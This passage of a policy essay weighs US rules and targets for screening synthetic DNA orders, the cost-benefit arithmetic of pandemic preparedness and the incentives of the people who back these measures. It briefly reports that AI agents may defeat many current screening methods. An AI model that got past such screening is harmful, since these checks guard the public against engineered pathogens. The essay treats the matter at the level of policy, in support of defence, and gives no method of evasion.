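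Under the new policy, scientists with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test whether screeners and suppliers can be fooled. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must also block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Offenders can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

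NTI points out that none of this binds privately funded laboratories, or suppliers that serve only them. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on available funding. U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had already proposed the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would have the Commerce Department regulate DNA synthesis security. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill and cover every supplier in the American market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks such rules could spread abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell to Americans.

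Joshua Monrad, Janika Schmitt and Tessa Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out what success would look like by 2030. They work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit organisation that supports biosecurity projects. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, the share of all suppliers that would catch a dangerous order is

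0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent

This would protect well against an attacker who chose a supplier at random, but much less well against one who knew which suppliers were careless. As with Strope's dry-dock, the weakest part would then determine the strength of the whole. Sentinel Bio therefore has a third target, to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. (The fourth is to keep DNA cheap and easy to obtain for legitimate customers.)

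Even these targets may not be enough. Monrad and colleagues report that technical advances over the previous six months have made the usual form of screening insufficient on its own, and that AI agents may defeat many current methods unless developers improve those methods. A break-even calculation for screening should therefore use the share of attacks that screening will stop in a few years, which could be lower than the share it stops today.

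### Who gains from a threat without a price

Critics of preparedness can object that a threat no one can put a price on can justify any amount of spending, and that the people who define the threat tend to benefit. Lakoff's SSRC essay gives this objection some support, since he expected the response to Hurricane Katrina to give the federal government and the military more power over emergencies. The surge in biodefence budgets after 2001 is also consistent with the objection.

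AI-enabled pandemics could follow the same pattern. The Belfer Center recommends licensed private auditors for AI models, a federal licensing scheme for sensitive laboratory equipment and several new monitoring systems. Its summary gives neither a cost nor a probability for any of them, so a reader who doubts that one is worth the money has no figure to dispute. The summary also combines the danger of an attack with the need to keep America's technological lead over China. Each proposal may be sensible, but auditors and equipment makers would profit from some of them.

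Break-even analysis does not automatically solve this problem, because an advocate can lower the required probability by imagining a larger disaster. The death of all 8 billion people, valued at $1.3 million each, would be a loss of about $10,400 trillion. The $10 billion programme that prevents a fifth of the loss is then worth its cost if the yearly probability of the disaster exceeds about 1 in 200,000. No historical record could show that the probability is lower than that. Critics would do better to ask for evidence that the programme would prevent a fifth of such a disaster.

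The supporters of a measure may also have something to gain from it. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory synthesis screening. Scholars at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise the letter, and FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents its signatories as evidence of broad support. A sceptic might discount the AI executives' support because the rules they were asking for would apply to another industry.

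However, leaders of American DNA companies signed it too. They may have commercial reasons, since suppliers that screen currently compete with others that save money by not screening. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, as a challenge for screening policy. The interests of companies that screen seem to match the public's in this case, but Congress should still check that the rules don't simply make it hard for new suppliers to enter the market.

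Advocates of preparedness can reply that demanding a base rate also benefits particular groups, since it favours inaction, which suits suppliers that don't want to screen and developers that would prefer fewer restrictions. By the rule of three, it would take 600 years without an AI-enabled pandemic, with the models staying the same throughout, to show from the record alone that the yearly probability is below 0.5 per cent. A government that waits for a usable rate has in effect decided to accept the first few catastrophes, and it ought to defend that decision as openly as it would a budget.

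The reply justifies acting without a base rate, but advocates should still give numbers. They can state what a measure would cost, how large a loss they fear, what share of it they expect the measure to prevent, and how low the probability would have to be for them to change their minds. This should be easy for measures that natural pandemics already justify. Critics and advocates would probably still disagree about model restrictions, but they could see whether they disagree about the threat or the remedy.

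Spending on this threat has had limits so far. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing the machines that make DNA inside laboratories, although their own plan requires it. They have long championed screening, but say they would give it a lower priority if technical change made it less reliable. They do not say how unreliable it would have to become.
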